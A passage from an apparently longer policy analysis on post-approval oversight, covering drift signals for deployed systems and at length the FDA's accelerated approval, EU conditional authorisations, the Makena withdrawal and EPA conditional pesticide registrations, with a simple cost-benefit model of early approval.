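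Computing power is easy to define and gives companies a clear answer, but it is a poor measure of a change in risk. Training away a model's refusals, for example, may take very little computing. The guidelines use computing power to determine who has to document a general-purpose model, not to measure danger. A hospital should not conclude that a fine-tuned model is as safe as the original because the fine-tuning was small. If the model is part of a high-risk system, the rule on substantial modification can still apply, since it is based on compliance and purpose, regardless of how much computing the change took.

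### Changes around an unchanged system

All these rules are better at detecting a change to the system than a change around it.

| Rule | Change to the system | Change around it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | New algorithms need tests, and sometimes senior approval | New missions, places, targets and countermeasures count, but mostly as planners describe them |
| FDA change plan | The maker compares each change with the plan | The plan lists changes to the device, so a new mix of patients may not appear in it |
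| EU rule on substantial modification | The provider compares the change with its first assessment | A new purpose can count, but a new mix of users doesn't by itself |
| EU fine-tuning guidelines | The company compares amounts of computing power | Not considered |

The reason is mostly practical. An engineer who changes software knows about it, gives the new version a number and usually needs permission to release it. Changes in the weather or in patients' habits don't go through a release process. If a hospital starts using the X-ray program on teenagers, the maker has modified nothing and may not find out for months. A robotaxi company in California does have to ask before it serves a larger area, but not when traffic in its existing area changes.

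European and American rules partly address such changes. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale, and device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. But injury reports come only after someone has been hurt, so a reviewer should also look for earlier evidence that the conditions have changed.

Tracking the conditions of use can reveal a change much earlier than counting errors, as the detector from the first section shows. Suppose the share of uses in poor conditions rises from the 5% in its maker's test to 10%. The error rate then rises from 0.345% to 0.59%, which is above the limit of 0.5%. In 200 uses, the expected number of errors rises only from 0.7 to 1.2, too small a difference to notice, while the expected number of uses in poor conditions rises from 10 to 20. If the device records the conditions of each use,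 an alarm can track that number without anyone checking whether the detector was right. An alarm set to go off at 18 or more uses in poor conditions would catch the change about 70% of the time in a single batch of 200, and would go off by mistake only about 1% of the time.

Similar signals exist for other systems, though the thresholds would have to come from test results and experience.

| System | Signal | What it might reveal |
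|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicle | More requests for operator help, or more targets unlike those in the tests | New ground, or an enemy that has changed its tactics |
| X-ray program | A shift in patients' ages or in the make of machine | Use on patients outside the approval |
| General-purpose chatbot | A growing share of health questions | A use that has become normal since the review |
| Targeting software | Analysts reject fewer names and spend less time on each | Better software, or analysts who have stopped checking |

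The targeting example shows why a signal should start an inquiry and not decide its result. A fall in rejections could mean that the analysts had become careless, or that the software was making fewer mistakes. To find out which, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the names the analysts accepted.

False alarms also limit how much work a trigger should set off. A maker that runs the detector's test at 100 sites every week would get about one false alarm a week even if nothing had changed. It could reasonably spend an hour checking each alarm, but it couldn't repeat the whole approval every time. So the first response should be a small check, such as looking at the next 200 uses, and a full review should follow only if the change persists. Where one mistake could kill many people, the deployer should stop using the system in the new conditions while it checks.

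Logs contain only the conditions that somebody chose to record, so a detector that records light but not temperature will miss an unusually cold winter. If an approval depends on an assumption that no sensor covers, the reviewer can give the approval an expiry date. For example, an approval that assumes the enemy wears uniforms could lapse after three months unless an intelligence officer confirms that the enemy still does. If the approval names that officer, the commander knows whom to ask before the date passes.

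## Approving early and requiring proof afterwards

An approval with an expiry date can also give a maker time to collect missing evidence. Regulators sometimes let a product onto the market before anyone has shown that it brings the benefit people want from it, on condition that the maker proves this later. Unlike a limit on who may use a drug, which reduces the risk from the first day, a duty to run a trial protects nobody until the regulator acts on the results.

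### Approving a cancer drug because tumours shrink

The FDA introduced *accelerated approval* in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious diseases. The FDA can approve such a drug before knowing whether patients live longer or feel better, based on the drug's effect on a *surrogate endpoint*. This is an earlier measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

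A withdrawal may end approval for only one of a drug's uses. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, because the confirmatory trial hadn't shown longer survival. Zepzelca remains approved as a maintenance treatment alongside another medicine (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors can therefore still prescribe it off-label for the use it lost.

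A surrogate can be misleading if it leaves out harm that the drug does. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and deaths from the treatment helped explain why patients did not live longer.

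### An approval that continues and one that lapses

The European Union's version, *conditional marketing authorisation*, lasts one year, and the company can renew it while completing its *specific obligations*, which are mostly clinical trials. To get the authorisation, the company must show that the benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far, that the medicine meets an unmet need, and that it will probably be able to provide full data.

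An accelerated approval in the US continues until somebody ends it, so a company whose drug may not work gains sales from every month of delay. A European authorisation instead lapses unless the regulator renews it, which should give the company a reason to hurry.

In its first ten years, however, the European default never removed a drug. The European Medicines Agency's review *Conditional marketing authorisation* counts 30 authorisations between July 2006 and June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations after an average of four years, makers had withdrawn two flu vaccines for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional.

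One reason is that the regulator can renew an authorisation and move the deadline. Companies submitted results more than a month late for only four of the 57 obligations they had completed, but the agency had already extended the due dates of 17. The longest extension, for a trial of the lymphoma drug Adcetris, was five years, because few people have the disease. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) found changes to 27 of the 69 obligations it examined, or 39%. Some changes were sensible. For example, one company stopped a trial on whether breast cancer spreads to the brain because it spread there less often than expected, and supplied data from three other trials instead.

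The case of Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is harder to defend. In November 2016 the agency's experts concluded that the required study had not confirmed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They recommended another study instead of letting the authorisation lapse. The European Commission did not refuse to renew the authorisation until March 2025. An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to let an approval expire, and refusing renewal takes a drug away from patients just as withdrawal does.

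### How often the proof arrives

The best-known study of the American record is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024). It covers 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. Every company had had at least five years to finish its trial, but only 43% of these uses had a demonstrated clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Liu and colleagues found no such benefit for another 41%, and the remaining 15% had no results yet.

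Yet the FDA had converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval, according to the American Association for Cancer Research. The gap arises because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate, so a company can meet its condition without showing that patients live longer or feel better. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of the 48 conversions they examined relied on a surrogate.

The 43% may understate how many of the drugs work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which narrows the difference in survival. A drug that helps patients can also fail in a trial that is too small. But doctors and patients were supposed to know after five years whether the drugs worked, and for most of them they still had no evidence of a benefit that patients would notice.

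Three other studies cover longer periods. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* follows cancer drugs approved up to 2022. The other two include all diseases. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* comes from Friends of Cancer Research, which supports the programme, and *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* runs to 2025.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
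|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR, on Liu and colleagues' study | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* | 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* | All diseases, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

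Friends of Cancer Research found that 79% of the drugs still waiting had received approval within the previous five years. The last study in the table also reports that the average time to conversion fell from 57 months for 1992–2014 to about 38 months for 2015–2025. If those periods refer to the date of accelerated approval, part of the fall doesn't reflect faster conversion, because a drug approved in 2022 could count as converted only if its trial had finished within about three years.

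Many trials are late. Researchers tracked 177 required trials for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021, and 54 of the 100 that were complete or due by September 2021 had missed their deadline, HCPLive reported. Trials for diseases other than cancer were more likely to be late, according to RAPS. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had passed their original completion date. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many studies the FDA has ordered are still behind schedule or overdue, though that investigation covers safety studies and medical devices as well as accelerated approvals.

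### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because it reduced births before 37 weeks in one trial. That trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and measured births before 35 weeks, as well as illness and death among the babies. In 2019 it found no significant effect on either. The drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

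The dates of the formal proceedings come from Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*.

| Stage | When | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial | February 2011 to 2019 | Recruiting and following a large number of women, most of them outside the United States |
| Deciding to propose withdrawal | 2019 to October 2020 | A debate over whether some groups of women might still benefit |
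| Granting a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | The company got extra time for its evidence, then waited eight months for an answer |
| Preparing the hearing | August 2021 to October 2022 | Disputes over documents, agreeing on questions, choosing advisers |
| Reaching a decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | A report on the hearing, written replies, the final ruling |

The trial took much longer than the legal dispute. As with off-label prescribing, women in the United States could get the drug without joining the trial, which probably contributed to the delay and to the reliance on foreign patients. That reliance later gave the company an argument against the result.

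Fair procedure caused some of the later delays. The acting head of the FDA stepped aside because she had worked on the case, so the chief scientist had to decide whether to hold a hearing. Witten, who presided over the hearing, asked both sides what kinds of experts should advise the agency, and nine of the sixteen advisers were temporary members. But Makena remained on sale throughout, so the company had no reason to hurry.

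The company, Covis, agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. It argued that the women in this trial were at lower risk than those in the first, so there were too few premature births for a trial of this size to detect an effect. That concern is reasonable, but FDA scientists looked for groups of women who might have benefited and found none. When they applied one of Covis's new analyses to the first trial, they did not find the same pattern.

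Searching a failed trial for a group that benefited is risky because some group will often appear to benefit by chance. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one group, and researchers examine 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed Makena's benefit. Thirteen voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that it prevented premature births, one voted that it did, and one abstained.

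The FDA refused Covis's request to delay the withdrawal, as BioPharma Dive reported, and ended the approval of eight generic versions the same day. The withdrawal was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, according to Fortune (2023). Avastin had lost its breast cancer approval in 2011 after a similar dispute but stayed approved for other uses. In earlier cases where a drug could have lost all its approved uses, companies had withdrawn it voluntarily.

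Makena could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. Women faced these risks for four years after a large trial found no benefit from the drug.

### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA new powers over the trials and the withdrawals. These powers did not apply to Makena, because the agency had already begun that case.

The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the one used for Makena, although the FDA must still invite public comments and publish its responses, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy.

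FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says that a confirmatory trial is generally under way if it has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients and looks likely to finish on time. The agency may insist on full enrolment before approval where recruitment would be especially hard afterwards. It may also waive the requirement that a trial be under way, such as for some very rare diseases or for a vaccine that researchers can test only during an outbreak.

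Starting the confirmatory trial earlier probably helps. Among cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval, the median wait was 2.78 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.59 years if it wasn't, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports a smaller gap from FDA data, three years against 4.9. Some of the difference may be due to the companies, since one with a promising drug and plenty of money can more easily start early. Both comparisons also leave out drugs that never won regular approval.

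Companies have responded to the new rule. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* reports that of 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but a vaccine for a tropical disease had a confirmatory trial under way or complete. It is still unknown whether those trials will finish sooner.

There is less evidence on faster withdrawal, because companies have contested only three withdrawals. Under the old rules, withdrawal took 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. Under the new law it took seven months for Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, and the head of the FDA's cancer centre still called the process "arduous", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. California's road regulator suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of a crash. There were six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021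 and there have been 25 since, but the increase began before the law passed and most companies agreed to withdraw.

The effect of the new powers also depends on the FDA's willingness to use them. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the drug raised patients' levels of a missing muscle protein. The levels reached less than 1% of normal, though key FDA staff had thought at least 10% was needed to predict a benefit. The company, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it reported that two similar drugs had not significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs in trials, but said it would still seek full approval for them.

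A regulator can also avoid these obligations by granting regular approval on weak evidence. A study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025 found that approvals increasingly rest on trials without a comparison group and on tumour response. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports the researchers' concern that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. The 2022 law does not require a company to run a confirmatory trial if its drug gets regular approval on a surrogate endpoint.

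### Pesticides whose missing studies nobody tracked

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can grant a *conditional registration*, which allows a company to sell a pesticide while it produces missing data, usually within one to four years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often companies submitted the missing data as required, but its report *Pesticides* (2013) concluded that nobody knew.

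The EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 registered pesticides as conditional. The true number was lower, partly because officials could not change an entry after a company met its conditions, and partly because staff had used the label for unrelated matters. The database also could not flag overdue studies. Each product manager was responsible for about 800 registrations, and some relied on handwritten notes or memory.

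A company may not submit the required studies, or the regulator may not examine them. The EPA conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in 2002 and required two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012, a routine review found that the company had never submitted them. For the insecticide acetamiprid, the company did submit a study on honeybees, but about ten years after registration, the same kind of review found that the EPA still hadn't examined it.

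The EPA said its record-keeping had not made pesticides less safe, because it had judged each product's risks acceptable before registering it. AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014) reported that the agency had published a table showing that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data on new active ingredients registered since 2000. The table is reassuring about most products, but shows little about how long the EPA took to notice the exceptions. Officials could not recall ever cancelling a registration because of the later data. Their first judgements may all have been right, or some of the missing studies may have been ones that would have changed their minds.

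In 1986 the GAO reported that the EPA lacked a tracking system, and the EPA replied that it was developing one. According to the GAO, an automated system was in place by June 2024. By then the EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients.

### Years of life gained by not waiting

The case for accelerated approval is that waiting for proof also causes deaths. The maker of Keytruda, a cancer drug that greatly improved survival in advanced melanoma, says the programme brought it to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

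*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate for patients on Medicare. It combines insurance records with trial results for 90 drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 patients got early access and gained a total of 76,164 years of life. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The extra cost to Medicare was about $263,000 per year of life gained.

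The estimate may be too generous because it counts early access as lasting until the FDA converted the approval. If early approval slowed the trial, patients would otherwise have had the proven drug sooner, yet the method counts that delay as a benefit of the programme.

Defenders also argue that withdrawals show the system is working, and they are right that some failures are to be expected in a programme for promising but unproven drugs. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, perfect regulators would eventually withdraw about half of them. A programme with no withdrawals would probably be too cautious about approving drugs or unwilling to remove them. The number of withdrawals therefore can't settle the dispute, and how long they take matters more.

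Suppose a drug has a chance q of working and N patients take it each year. If it works, it adds b years to each patient's life. If it doesn't, its side effects, or the better treatments patients miss, cost each of them h years. Let T₀ be how long the trial would take without early approval, T₁ how long it takes with early approval, and W the time from a failed result to withdrawal. The expected gain from approving early is then

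q × b × N × T₀ − (1 − q) × h × N × (T₁ + W).

The benefit lasts only for T₀, because after that patients would have had a working drug anyway. The harm continues until withdrawal. As an example, suppose that q = 0.5, N = 1,000, b = 0.5 and h = 0.2, and that the trial would take three years without early approval.

| Timing | Benefit if it works, times its chance | Harm if it fails, times its chance | Expected gain in years of life |
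|---|---|---|---|
| Trial takes 3 years, immediate withdrawal | 750 | 300 | 450 |
| Trial takes 5 years, withdrawal 1 year later | 750 | 600 | 150 |
| Trial takes 8 years, withdrawal 4 years later | 750 | 1,200 | −450 |

The last row uses roughly Makena's timing, but the other numbers are invented. Approving the same drug on the same evidence can do good or harm, depending on how quickly the company finishes the trial and the regulator acts on the results.

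Researchers have some of the data needed to choose between the two readings. They know how many early approvals are converted to full approval or withdrawn, and roughly how long each takes. They know much less about how many patients took each failed drug, how many it harmed, and how many received it after the trial failed. The FDA could publish the date of each failed result next to the date of withdrawal, and insurers could count the patients treated in between. Trials would also have to measure survival or quality of life, because a conversion based on a second surrogate doesn't show that the first one predicted a benefit to patients.

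T₀, the time a trial would have taken without early approval, is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it. Comparing similar drugs approved before and after the 2022 law would help. The drugs approved in 2023 will reach five years on the market in 2028, when researchers can repeat Liu and colleagues' count for them.
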